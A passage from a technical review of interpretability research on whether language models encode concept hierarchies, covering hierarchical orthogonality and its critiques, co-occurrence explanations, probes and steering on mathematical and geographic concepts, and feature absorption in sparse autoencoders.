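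The main test checked for hierarchical orthogonality. For the noun synsets, the cosine between ℓ_parent and ℓ_child − ℓ_parent was close to 0, as (a) predicts. It was also close to 0 for verbs, and for nouns in LLaMA-3-8B, a larger model from another developer.

### Joy, nonsense and random numbers

Golechha and colleagues ran Park's code with the same settings on other lists of words. For one experiment, they had ChatGPT sort emotion words under headings such as joy ("mirth", "bliss") and sadness ("anguish", "melancholy"). They plotted the words on two axes, one for emotions in general and one for sadness. Since joy and sadness are opposites, they expected the joy words to have negative values on the sadness axis. The joy words clustered around zero instead, and the plot looked much like Park's plots for animals.

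Golechha and colleagues also made up five categories of about a hundred unrelated things each. One starts with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". These categories produced the same right angles and simplices. The animal categories also produced them after the researchers replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random, untrained ones.

An example with six tokens, a to f, in six dimensions shows how this can happen. According to Golechha and colleagues, when there are at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening can make all the token vectors perpendicular, whatever they were before. We can then write a as (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), b as (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and so on. Now let a, b and c be "bleggs" and d, e and f "rubes", and divide the bleggs into a "lant" (a), a "nant" (b) and a "blip" (c). None of these words means anything. The vectors that satisfy Park's definition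 are the averages of each category's tokens:

- ℓ_blegg = (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0)
- ℓ_rube = (0, 0, 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓)
- ℓ_lant = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)
- ℓ_nant = (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0)

The first three parts of the theorem then hold exactly:

- (a) ℓ_blegg·(ℓ_lant − ℓ_blegg) = ⅓ − ⅓ = 0
- (b) ℓ_blegg·(ℓ_lant − ℓ_nant) = ⅓ − ⅓ = 0
- (c) (ℓ_blegg − ℓ_rube)·(ℓ_lant − ℓ_nant) = ⅓ − ⅓ = 0

Golechha and colleagues wrote the blegg vector as the sum of a, b and c, which would make (a) equal 1 − 3 = −2 instead of zero. Their point stands if the sum is replaced with the average, which has the length that Park's definition requires. Park's whitening also subtracts the mean first, which leaves the six vectors at slightly more than right angles (a cosine of −0.2), but averages of these vectors still make all three products zero. Any other consistent way of sorting the six letters would work too.

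Gemma has about 125 times as many tokens as dimensions, so its token vectors cannot all be perpendicular. But random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, because their cosine averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√n in n dimensions, or about 0.02 in Gemma's 2,048. Golechha and colleagues conclude that the theorem should hold approximately for most made-up hierarchies, and that the published patterns are a trivial result of whitening and high dimension.

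The emotion experiment is weaker than the others. Under Park's definition, a word that isn't about sadness should have a projection of zero on the sadness vector, so joy words should fall near zero, as they do. A practical limitation, as Golechha and colleagues point out, is that subtracting the sadness vector would not steer a model towards joy. That would require the difference between the joy and sadness vectors.

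The nonsense categories are harder to dismiss, because they show that the plots can't be used to tell a real hierarchy from an invented one. A commenter on the post pointed out that the animal axis in Park's plot is estimated from a list that already includes the mammal words, so mammals are bound to score high on both the animal and the mammal axis. The same is true of any invented list and its sublists.

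### The split-data reply

The published version of Park and colleagues' paper includes controls that separate high dimension from the other possible causes. In one, they replaced each child's parent with a randomly chosen concept, and the cosine was then far from 0. This is expected, because if two vectors p and c are perpendicular and equally long, then p·(c − p) = −‖p‖², and the cosine between p and c − p is about −0.71. So (a) does not hold for vectors that are merely perpendicular. It requires the child's vector to contain the parent's, which high dimension alone does not produce.

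However, shared words can produce it. When Park and colleagues shuffled the vocabulary but kept the word lists, (a) still held. Shuffling turns every synset into a nonsense category of the same size, so this result agrees with Golechha and colleagues. An appendix to the paper explains why. Suppose a parent has N words with random, nearly perpendicular vectors of squared length d, and the child has some of these words. The dot product of the child's average with the parent's average and the squared length of the parent's average then both equal d/N, so their difference is zero. The six-token example is the case where N = 3 and d = 1.

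To remove this effect, Park and colleagues estimated each vector from a separate random 70% of its synset's words, so a word used for "bird" might be missing from the estimate for "animal". The cosines stayed close to 0 with the real vectors but moved to around −0.2 with the shuffled ones, about nine times the standard deviation expected for the cosine between two random directions in this space.

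The six-token example shows why shuffled vectors fail. If we estimate the blegg vector from b and c only, we get (0, ½, ½, 0, 0, 0). Its product with ℓ_lant − ℓ_blegg is now −½, because a made-up category gives no information about the members we left out. Extending the appendix's calculation to 70% samples of random words gives a cosine of about −0.24 if the child has half of its parent's words, and −0.16 if it has a quarter. The shuffled result is therefore about what we would expect from random vectors, and the result for the real vectors is clearly different.

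The split-data test is evidence that hierarchical orthogonality is not only a by-product of whitening and high dimension. WordNet's categories pass the test, while whitened nonsense categories of the same size and in the same number of dimensions fail it. Nava and Wyart repeated the test on Gemma and again found cosines close to 0, though they obtained the same pattern from word co-occurrence alone. Gangloff applied Park's estimator to mathematical concepts and did not find the pattern.

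The result supports a more limited claim about hierarchy than the theorem suggests. For average vectors, (a) means that a child's words lie as far along the parent's vector, on average, as the parent's words do in general. The test with held-out words had already shown that, with real vectors, animal words left out of the estimate project onto the animal vector about as strongly as those used in it. A random half of the animal words, treated as a "child" of animal, should therefore also pass the split-data test. This makes the test good evidence that the parent is a real category for the model, but much weaker evidence that the child is one. The evidence for the child comes from its own held-out words and from the similarity of siblings.

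The direction of inclusion in the test also comes from WordNet. The researchers put the bird words on the animal list and estimated the animal vector from that list. In both the real and the shuffled data, a category with fewer words tends to have a longer average vector, because averaging over more words cancels more of their differences. A longer vector for birds than for animals is therefore not enough to show that the model itself represents birds as included in animals.

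The role of whitening remains open. When Park and colleagues centred the vectors without whitening them, the cosines were no longer close to 0, which they take as support for the causal inner product. Muchane and colleagues similarly found that their hierarchical dictionary learned no meaningful latents from unwhitened unembedding vectors. But Golechha and colleagues could reply that if a pattern appears only after a particular transformation, it depends partly on that transformation. The shuffled controls show that whitening alone does not produce the pattern, but they don't establish that this version of whitening, with its free numbers all set to one, is the right way to measure angles in a model.

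### What is left of the polytopes

The evidence for the polytope claim is weaker. Any three points that do not lie on one line form a triangle, and any four that do not lie in one plane form a tetrahedron. In 2,048 dimensions, the vectors of four categories will almost certainly form a tetrahedron, whether or not the categories are related. Golechha and colleagues add that a random vector will almost never fall inside such a shape, so finding other concepts outside it is also uninformative. The split-data control applies to the angles between parents and children, so it does not support the polytope claim.

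The theory's prediction that each category's words gather at that category's corner, instead of spreading over the shape, could still be informative. In Park and colleagues' plots for Gemma, the words for mammals, birds and fish concentrate near separate corners. But these plots use vectors estimated from the same words they display, which makes such clustering more likely. The word lists for the animal plots also came from ChatGPT, with a manual check, because WordNet's divisions of "animal" include unfamiliar ones such as "chordate". The plots therefore provide little evidence about WordNet in particular. The held-out words are stronger evidence for the prediction, but only for one corner at a time.

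### Beyond single tokens and the last layer

Even where the geometry is real, it describes only a fixed table of token vectors at the model's output. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their method for estimating the causal inner product works only for the final layer. Someone overseeing a model would often want to read earlier layers, and many concepts have names longer than one token.

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) addresses both limits with a different method. The researchers learned a linear map from the activation for a child, such as a species, to the activation for its parent in a later layer. They used this map to derive a vector for each parent, then predicted a new child's parent by choosing the vector with the largest dot product. They trained on some branches of each hierarchy and tested on others, in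 four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The predictions were right 74% to 84% of the time, averaged over five domains. Accuracy fell below 2% when the researchers shuffled the parents within a level, so the map captures more than the difference between specific and general concepts.

These figures cover only items that the models had already answered correctly in a multiple-choice test, and one of the domains uses "is part of" (Tokyo is part of Japan) instead of "is a kind of". Also, a parent that could be read from an activation could not always be used to change the model's answer. For organisms, parents could be read from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with an accuracy of 0.80, but replacing one parent's vector with another's changed the model's answer as intended only 12% of the time.

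The method predicts each level separately, so its predictions can contradict each other. It correctly predicted "Cetacea", the group of whales and dolphins, from Llama 3.1 8B's activations for "dolphin", but one level higher it predicted "fish" instead of "mammal".

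## Does the match go beyond which words occur together?

In English text, "bird" appears near "fish" more often than near "theorem". A language model learns from such text, so its vectors could resemble WordNet just because words for related things appear together. WordNet's categories might pass the split-data test for hierarchical orthogonality even if the model had learned nothing about which category includes which. To test this, researchers compute the same measures from word counts and check what the model adds.

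### A taxonomy from word counts

Nava and Wyart took the English Wikipedia, kept only the words that WordNet lists as nouns, and counted how often each pair appears within 16 words of each other, giving closer pairs more weight. Let P(i, j) be the probability of finding words i and j together, and P(i) and P(j) the probabilities of the single words. The strength of the association is

M(i, j) = 2 · (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / (P(i, j) + P(i)P(j))

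This is 0 if the words appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they appear together three times as often. It cannot exceed 2.

On average, M falls by about 70% with each step between two words in WordNet, following the curve 1.967 · e^(−1.235d) for words d steps apart. This means words one step apart appear together about 1.8 times as often as chance predicts, words two steps apart about 1.2 times as often, and words four steps apart only about 1% more often.

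These averages are enough to predict the geometry of word2vec, which gives each word a vector based on the words around it. The vectors depend mainly on the leading eigenvectors of the table M. An eigenvector assigns a number to each word. If we replace each word's number with the sum of all the numbers, weighted by that word's row of M, every number is multiplied by the same factor, called the eigenvalue. The leading eigenvectors have the largest eigenvalues and account for most of the variation among the word vectors.

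The organism tree from the first section makes a convenient example. To keep the numbers round, suppose that the strength is 16 for a word with itself and halves with every step, to 8, 4, 2 and 1. The four leading eigenvectors are then:

| Pattern | organism | animal | bird | fish | plant | flower | tree | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level in the tree | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 | 1 | 42.2 |
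| Animals against plants | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 24 |
| Bird against fish | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Flower against tree | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 12 |

We can check the animal-plant pattern at "bird". The word itself contributes 16, "animal" 8 and "fish" 4, while "plant" subtracts 2 and "flower" and "tree" subtract 1 each. The total is 24, or 24 times the starting value of 1. The broad animal-plant split has a larger eigenvalue than the two finer splits, so it accounts for more of the variation.

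Nava and Wyart prove that the same order holds in any tree where every word above the bottom level has two children, as long as M is positive and falls with distance. Their proof starts from the tree's symmetry, since swapping the two branches below a word leaves all distances unchanged. Each eigenvector can therefore be chosen either to depend only on level or to contrast the two branches below a single word. They then show that the part of the table describing splits in a small branch reappears unchanged as a corner of the part for a larger branch. Adding rows and columns to a symmetric table can't lower its largest eigenvalue, so the leading split of a larger branch has an eigenvalue at least as large as that of a smaller branch.

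The patterns reproduce how words are grouped and how far apart they are, but not which category includes which, since M(i, j) always equals M(j, i). The first pattern gives more general words higher numbers only because the most general word is at the centre of a balanced tree. In the chain organism, animal, bird, owl, the same calculation gives "organism" and "owl" equal numbers, because each is at one end.

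An earlier theory had already produced a coarse-to-fine order in a different setting. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli studied networks that receive an item, such as a canary, and learn to output its properties, such as flying. The networks have two layers of weights and no nonlinear step between them. Starting from small weights, such a network learns each dimension of the singular value decomposition of its training data separately, in a time of roughly

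t = (τ / s) · ln(s / ε)

Here, s is the strength of the dimension, τ sets the speed of learning, and ε is the small starting value. A dimension that is twice as strong takes about half as long to learn. The network therefore separates animals from plants first, and later separates birds from fish and flowers from trees. In a network with only one layer of weights, all dimensions approach their final strength at the same rate, so these stages don't appear.

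The theory by Saxe et al. needs a table of properties that already contains the hierarchy, whereas Nava and Wyart start from plain text. The theory's coarse-to-fine order also describes stages of training, not the geometry of the finished vectors.

### The tests on word2vec and Gemma

Individual word pairs scatter widely around the average, so noise could hide the predicted splits. To check, Nava and Wyart sampled 15-word trees from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each root word, such as "organism" or "cognition". For each tree, they computed the leading eigenvectors from the fitted curve and from the real vectors, and measured the overlap between the spaces they span. The overlap was clearly higher than for shuffled vectors, for both word2vec vectors and Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors. It was also higher than in a stricter control that kept each tree's 15 vectors and only shuffled their places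 in the tree.

The word2vec result is less surprising than the Gemma result because the researchers computed the word2vec vectors directly from the table M instead of training them. That test mainly confirms that real word counts follow WordNet closely enough for the splits to appear. For Gemma, the curve is a real prediction because the researchers fitted it to Wikipedia without using the model.

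Only 21 root words had enough descendants for 15-word trees. For seven-word trees, 144 did, and the result held for most of them. The researchers also excluded words without a clear main sense. In the middle layers of Gemma-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap was much weaker, though still above the controls. These layers were tested on single words without context, so activations in ordinary text may behave differently.

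Nava and Wyart then applied Park and colleagues' split-data test to vectors that did not come from a language model. They computed a table of strengths from WordNet distances and the fitted curve, derived word vectors from the table, and used these to estimate the category vectors. The cosine between a parent's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was again close to 0, and it moved well away from 0 when they replaced the parents with random concepts. The cosines varied more than Gemma's and were not exactly 0 even without noise.

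The artificial vectors came from a table of distances, which does not record which of two words includes the other. Near-orthogonality in the split-data test is therefore not evidence that Gemma represents this, but it is still evidence that the model's categories are real groups of words.

Nava and Wyart's experiment supports the claim that word co-occurrence is enough to produce this geometry. It does not establish their stronger conclusion, that usefulness to the model does not drive the geometry. Other factors could also contribute to how Gemma's vectors are arranged, and the theory does not cover how language models like Gemma learn.

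### Concept vectors for mathematical structures

A test for direction needs a taxonomy whose inclusions are undisputed and a comparison that holds distance constant. Gangloff designed such a test with 97 of the structures in the inclusion graph. A structure's ancestors are all the structures that include it, directly or through others, and the graph contains 520 structure-ancestor pairs.

A language model wrote up to 90 short texts about each structure. It was instructed not to name the structure, but the name appeared in 38% of the texts. Gangloff ran the texts through four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and built the concept vectors from the activations at the last token. A text's score on a concept is its projection onto that concept's vector.

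The main measure is a ratio. For fields and rings, r(field → ring) is the average score of texts about fields on the ring vector, divided by the average score of texts about rings on the same vector. It is 1 if texts about fields are as much about rings as the ring texts are, and 0 if they are no more so than the average text. Since every field is a ring but not every ring is a field, a vector that respects inclusion should meet two conditions:

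- **Containment:** Texts about a structure score higher on an ancestor than on an unrelated structure at the same distance in the graph.
- **Directionality:** The ratio from a structure to its ancestor is higher than the ratio from the ancestor to the structure.

The table gives the share of comparisons that came out as predicted at layer 16, with 95% intervals. Chance is 50%. The company DeepSeek trained the models with "R1" in their names on the outputs of its reasoning model R1.

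| | Containment | Directionality |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 55% (43–66%) | 56% (47–65%) |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 50% (38–63%) | 57% (48–66%) |
| R1-Llama-8B | 51% (39–64%) | 57% (49–65%) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52% (41–64%) | 54% (45–62%) |
| Word statistics | 50% (39–62%) | 47% (38–58%) |

By contrast, the ratio clearly falls with distance. It averages 0.72 to 0.85 from a structure to its parent and 0.52 to 0.59 to an ancestor two steps away. In R1-Qwen-7B, it is 0.42 at three steps and 0.26 at five.

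The result depends on whether distance in the graph is held constant. When Gangloff compared direct parents with unrelated structures, which are mostly far away in the graph, the parents had the higher ratio in about 90% of comparisons. That comparison alone would have suggested that concept vectors respect inclusion.

However, the intervals are wide, so a small effect is still possible. In R1-Qwen-7B, the average ratio was higher for ancestors than for unrelated structures at three steps (0.42 against 0.37), four steps (0.34 against 0.22) and five steps (0.26 against 0.18). Directionality was slightly above chance in all four models, but the models processed the same texts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four separate experiments would be. Any direction in these vectors is probably too weak to be useful for reading a hierarchy.

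The last row of the table comes from word statistics. Gangloff gave each word and word pair in a text a weight that rises with its frequency in that text and falls with the number of other texts that contain it. Gangloff then used a standard method to compress each text's weights to 512 numbers, which brought texts on the same subject close together even if they share no words. Vectors built from these numbers show the same decline with distance. After Gangloff subtracted the part of the models' ratios that word statistics predict, the remainder no longer fell with distance. So on this measure, the concept vectors show no relation to distance beyond what the vocabulary of the texts explains.

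Word statistics were also better at identifying which concept a text is about. Given one text about a concept and one about something else, they scored the first higher 98% of the time, compared with 72% to 79% for the models' middle and later layers. This comparison somewhat favors word statistics, because they cover the whole text while the concept vectors use only its last token. Averaging the activations over all tokens raised the models' figure to between 95% and 97%.

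Gangloff also tried Park and colleagues' estimator, with whitening, on 32 of the structures in two models. The cosine was −0.67 to −0.68, whereas hierarchical orthogonality requires 0. This is almost the same as the value for unrelated concepts (−0.70) and for any two perpendicular vectors of equal length (−0.71). The vector for a structure was therefore nearly perpendicular to its parent's and shared hardly any part with it.

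This does not contradict the result for Gemma, because the inputs differ. Gangloff points out that many mathematical concepts have multi-token names and are defined here by texts rather than single words. Overlap between the inputs probably matters too. Park and colleagues' animal vector is partly an average of bird words, whereas Gangloff's texts about rings are separate from the texts about fields, so anything the representations of rings and fields share would have to come from the model.

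### Where the direction can be found

The models do represent something that these vectors miss. Gangloff tested this with statements of the form "x is a c" or "x is not a c", where x is a particular object and c a structure. The informative cases are near misses, in which x belongs to a parent of c but not to c itself. One example is "S₃ is an abelian group". The symmetric group S₃, the six ways of rearranging three things, is a group, but it is not abelian because the order in which two rearrangements are combined matters. S₃ and abelian groups are closely related concepts, so closeness alone cannot show that the statement is false.

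Gangloff trained a linear probe to tell true statements from false ones using the model's activation at the last token. The probe tested on statements about abelian groups was trained only on statements about other structures, so it could not memorize which objects are abelian. It scored true statements above near-miss false statements about 85% of the time in R1-Qwen-7B and 98% in R1-Qwen-32B. The same kind of probe trained on word counts did so 20% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

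Gangloff ruled out the possibility that the probe succeeded by detecting that some objects, such as the rational numbers, belong to many structures. A probe trained on only the information about the object, with the information about the structure averaged away, scored below chance, at 41% to 43%. The full probe was still right 90% to 98% of the time when comparing statements about the same object.

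This experiment concerns whether an object belongs to a structure ("S₃ is a group"), not whether one structure includes another ("every abelian group is a group"). The two are closely related, because distinguishing abelian groups from groups requires information about which is narrower. But a probe for the first does not directly show that the model represents the second.

The concept vectors fail on the same material because they measure what a text is about, which can include properties its subject lacks. "The integers are a field" and "The integers are not a field" get nearly the same score on the field vector. Texts about S₃ score higher on "abelian group" than texts about the integers do, although only the integers form one. Gangloff attributes this to S₃ being the standard first example of a group that is not abelian, so texts about it focus heavily on whether order matters.

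A different choice of texts partly fixes this. Gangloff gave the models questions such as "Is S₃ an abelian group?" and took the activations at the object's name, before the model had processed the name of the structure. He then subtracted the average for objects outside the structure from the average for objects inside it. The resulting direction scored members higher than non-members in 82% to 89% of comparisons on objects that were not used to build it. It also worked on texts that never name the structures (73% to 89%). But on these texts, it got at most two right out of six pairs chosen to differ only in the structure in question, such as S₃ and the integers. The direction seems to separate members from non-members in general, but not reliably when they differ only in that structure.

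For everyday words, the evidence on direction is less controlled. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) reviews an experiment by Limisiewicz and Mareček in which a linear probe predicted both a word's depth in WordNet and its distance from other words, using only about twenty dimensions of BERT's vectors. In a tree, depth and distance together determine whether one category includes another. The review also covers a more sceptical probe study, which concluded that reusing training words in the test can inflate scores and that BERT does not represent "is a kind of" consistently.

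Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, trained and tested their probe on different words. The probe took the average activation over a short sentence such as "The word A relates to B" and classified B as more general than A, more specific, a synonym, an antonym or unrelated. In Llama 3.1 8B's best layers, it correctly classified 75% of the pairs in which B was more general and 84% of those in which B was more specific, where guessing would give 20%. The figures for GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, were 56% and 64%. These probes had to use word order, which is the only difference between "every field is a ring" and "every ring is a field", and which Nava and Wyart's counts and Gangloff's word statistics largely ignore.

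### Decodable and used

A relation is decodable if a simple method can extract it from a model's activations, and used if it affects what the model does next. An overseer who confuses the two may monitor a signal that does not affect the model's behaviour. Diera and Scherp found that changing certain latents in Llama 3.1 changes their probe's prediction, but they did not test whether it also changes the model's output.

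Sakata and colleagues measured both on the same examples, using their linear map from a child's activation to its parent's. The model's own computation between the two, for instance from "Tokyo" to "Japan", is not linear, but a linear map approximates it for small changes. Averaging this approximation over eight examples gives

parent activation ≈ W · (child activation) + b

Running the map backwards from "Japan" gives a vector for being part of Japan, in the same space as the activations for Tokyo. To test whether the model uses such vectors, the researchers gave it a question about the parent of Paris, subtracted the vector for France from the activation for "Paris", and added the one for Germany. They counted the edit as a success if "Germany" became more probable than "France".

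The averages over the five domains were:

| Model | Parent decoded | Parent decoded, shuffled labels | Answer changed | Answer changed, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84% | 1.8% | 57% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 0.7% | 56% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 81% | 0.7% | 47% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 1.6% | 35% | 1.4% |

The random directions had the same length as the real ones, so the effect depends on the direction, not just on disturbing the activations. The map also did better than simpler methods. In Llama 3.1 8B, averaging the activations of each parent's children decoded 40% of parents and changed 16% of answers, while a standard linear classifier decoded 55% and changed 35%.

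The gap between decoding a parent and changing the model's answer was clearest for research topics, such as information retrieval under information systems. On the examples that all four models had answered correctly, the method decoded 53% to 69% of the parents but changed only 12% to 19% of the answers. The gap was just as large for organisms in Qwen3 14B. Sharing one map across all domains also reduced the share of answers changed more than the share of parents decoded. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of answers changed fell from 56% to 36%, while the share of parents decoded fell from 75% to 66%.

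A failure to change the answer does not prove that the model ignores the relation. The figures for organisms came from multiple-choice questions. When the researchers instead used plain sentences such as "a dolphin is a mammal" as examples, the success rate for organisms rose from 57% to 80% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 41% to 63% in Qwen3 8B. In Qwen3 14B, the success rate of even the simple averaging method rose from 15% to 54%, so the low figure for this model reflects the question format as much as its use of the hierarchy.

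The effect also depends on the layer where the vectors are added. The researchers read the child's activation in Llama 3.1 8B at layer 12. Adding the vectors at every layer changed 56% of answers, adding them only at layers 1 to 10 changed 40%, and adding them only at layers 12 to 21 changed 4%. The model may have already passed the information on to later words by layer 12. If so, an overseer reading the name's activation at that layer would correctly see information the model had used, but could no longer correct the answer by changing the activation there.

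Sakata and colleagues also asked whether changing one link carries over to the levels above. It appeared to for Tiberias, a town in Israel. After they changed its activation towards Morocco, Llama 3.1 8B preferred Morocco to Israel, Northern Africa to Western Asia, and Africa to Asia in separate questions. Across all the places they tried to move to another continent, the model preferred the new country to the old one in 30% of cases, the new region in 56% and the new continent in 63%. So in at least 33% of cases, it preferred the new continent while still preferring the old country. This should not happen so often if the model derived the continent from the country. The pattern fits better with vectors that carry information about several levels at once.

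Gangloff's concept vectors have even less effect on what a model writes. When the prompt was unrelated to a concept, inserting one sentence about the concept into the model's text moved the text's score on that concept by 0.15 standard deviations, and a language model judge detected the difference. Steering with the concept vector moved the score by 0.21 standard deviations, but the judge detected almost no change in the text. The score would therefore have misled anyone using it to check whether steering had worked.

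### Which parts of the hierarchy each method recovers

| Method | Grouping | Distance | Direction of inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word co-occurrence (Nava and Wyart) | Yes | Yes, on average | No |
| Gemma's unembedding vectors (Nava and Wyart) | Yes | Agrees with the predicted pattern | Not shown |
| Concept vectors from texts (Gangloff) | Yes | Yes, but no better than word statistics | At or near chance |
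| Probe on statements (Gangloff) | Not tested | Not tested | Yes, for objects and structures |
| Probe on word pairs (Diera and Scherp) | Not tested | Not tested | Partly |
| Child-to-parent maps (Sakata and colleagues) | Yes, one level at a time | Not tested | Supplied by the researchers |

The entry for direction in the last row follows from the design, because the researchers decided which name was the child and which the parent, and offered the method only candidates from the right level. They also had no baseline from word statistics. "Tokyo" and "Japan" often appear together, so part of the decoding accuracy may come from co-occurrence, although the steering results show that the vectors can influence the model's answers.

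Agreement with a human taxonomy on grouping and distance is weak evidence that a model has learned more than which words occur together. Agreement on direction is better evidence, and the models pass the most careful test of it when they read a complete statement about an object and a structure. Without such a statement, the best direction Gangloff found still failed on most of the closest cases, which are the ones an overseer would need to tell a category from its parent.

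## What happens when a flat sparse dictionary learns a hierarchy?

A standard sparse autoencoder is flat, meaning that nothing in it relates one latent to another, but a hierarchy among its latents can still reflect the training loss as well as the model. The loss penalizes total activity, and when a child concept never appears without its parent, the autoencoder can easily reduce that activity by using one latent for both.

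### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents for the same layer. The smallest had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The middle one had three latents that together covered about the same text. One responded mainly to letters and another to digits. The third had no obvious pattern at first, but when the researchers decoded the strings, they found that it responded to those containing readable text. The largest dictionary had many more base64 latents. The researchers called this feature splitting.

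The finer latents also correspond to differences in the model's predictions. A latent in the smallest dictionary is active on "the" in mathematical prose and makes words like "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. In the largest dictionary, a similar latent for machine learning text makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, and one for abstract algebra does the same for "quotient" and "subgroup".

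Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return a fixed set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries summarize this set. If so, training dictionaries of increasing size would reveal the model's hierarchy from the top down. But they linked two latents whenever their activity was similar enough, and treated the one from the smaller dictionary as the parent, so the links don't establish which concept includes which. The links also didn't form a tree, because latents merged as well as split from one size to the next.

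The hierarchy also spans several dictionaries, while someone interpreting a model would normally use one. A single large dictionary may contain both a general latent and specific ones, and the general latent may then not behave as its label suggests.

### How absorption lowers the penalty

Suppose a text about some animal has the activation a, and a text about a dog has the activation a + d, where a and d are perpendicular vectors of length one. The vector a represents "animal", and d represents whatever distinguishes dogs from other animals. Park and colleagues' theory predicts this arrangement.

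Now compare two dictionaries with two latents each. The separate dictionary has the directions a and d. The merged dictionary has the directions a and (a + d)/√2, where dividing by √2 gives the second direction a length of one. To rebuild the activations exactly, the latents need these strengths:

| | Separate: "animal" | Separate: "dog" | Total | Merged: "animal" | Merged: "dog" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
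| Dog text | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Text about another animal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both dictionaries have zero squared error, so their losses differ only in the L1 penalty, which is lower for the merged dictionary. If a fifth of the animal texts are about dogs, merging reduces the average total strength from 1.2 to 1.08.

A simple encoder can produce these strengths. It computes the "animal" latent as ReLU((a − d)·h), which is 1 for h = a and 0 for h = a + d. It computes the "dog" latent as ReLU(√2 d·h), which is 0 for h = a and 1.41 for h = a + d. The "animal" latent now fires only for animals other than dogs, which is hard absorption, but its examples would still suggest the label "animal".

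The reconstruction loses nothing, because the "dog" latent's direction includes a. That direction, a + d, is also the correct vector for "dog" in Park and colleagues' theory. The error is that the "animal" latent is inactive when the input is about a dog.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) prove a more general version in *A is for Absorption*. In their version, the "dog" latent takes over a share δ of the "animal" direction, and the "animal" latent's strength on dog texts falls to 1 − δ. They allow decoder columns of any length, so the two latents' total strength on those texts falls from 2 to 1 as δ rises from 0 to 1. With columns of length one, the total is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which is 2 with no absorption, 1.62 at δ = ½ and 1.41 with full absorption. This total also keeps falling as δ rises, so training can move gradually from the separate dictionary to the merged one.

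They also trained small SAEs on artificial data with four perpendicular features. When the features appeared independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the child) could appear only together with another (the parent), the parent's latent did not activate whenever the child was present, and the two unrelated features were unaffected. A TopK-type SAE, which has no L1 penalty, showed the same pattern on a slightly larger problem. TopK limits how many latents can be active at once, so representing two features with one latent leaves room for another.

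Absorption can occur without strict inclusion. When the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent still dropped from 1.00 to 0.67 in the child's presence, a milder effect known as soft absorption. A gap in one latent's activity where another is active therefore doesn't prove an "is a kind of" relation, because a strong association can produce a partial gap.

### The first-letter test

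To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues chose spelling as their hierarchy because its answers are undisputed. Every occurrence of "short", for example, is also an occurrence of a word that starts with S. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and trained linear probes to read a word's first letter from the activation at that word. They then searched Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, for latents that also identified the first letter, using the dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

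One latent in layer 3 looked like a detector for words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of S-words it finds, was 0.81 out of 1. However, it did not activate on "short"; a latent for variants of that word did instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it activated about five times as strongly on "short" as the main latent did on other S-words, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

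The researchers then switched off one latent at a time and measured how far the correct letter's score fell relative to the other letters' scores. For "short", switching off the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. After they removed the S direction from this latent, switching it off had little effect. So the mismatch here comes from the dictionary, which had moved the information that "short" starts with S to a latent with a different label. The model still had this information and used it.

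To measure absorption across dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues first identified the main latents for each letter. A letter can have several because of ordinary splitting. One dictionary, for example, had separate latents for capital L and small l, which is harmless if one knows about both. They then looked for words on which none of the main latents activated but the probe was right. They counted such a word as absorbed if one other latent pointed slightly in the probe's direction (a cosine above 0.025) and switching it off had a clearly larger effect than switching off any other latent. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classified correctly.

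Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including ones they trained themselves on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The rate was higher for wider dictionaries and for sparser ones, varied a lot between letters, and showed no clear pattern across layers. The effect of width fits the dog example, because a wider dictionary has room for more specific latents, each of which can fire in place of the parent on the inputs it covers.

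Adjusting the sparsity does not solve the problem. In dictionaries with few active latents per input, the first-letter latents were usually right when active but missed many words. With many active latents, they missed fewer words but were active on more words that began with other letters. No SAE latent did as well as the probes.

The measured rates are probably too low because they leave out cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent is only weakened. The method also stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it produces its answer, and switching off latents at the original word has little effect. But spelling may be an unusually favourable case for absorption. A first letter is a property of the word itself, and thousands of words share it, so the test doesn't measure how often a latent for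 "bird" fails to activate on owls.

### What larger dictionaries add

If a large dictionary only split a small dictionary's latents into finer ones, its extra latents would add little new information. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by moving latents between dictionaries, which they call stitching. They used eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents for one layer of GPT-2 Small, and repeated the method on two Gemma Scope dictionaries.

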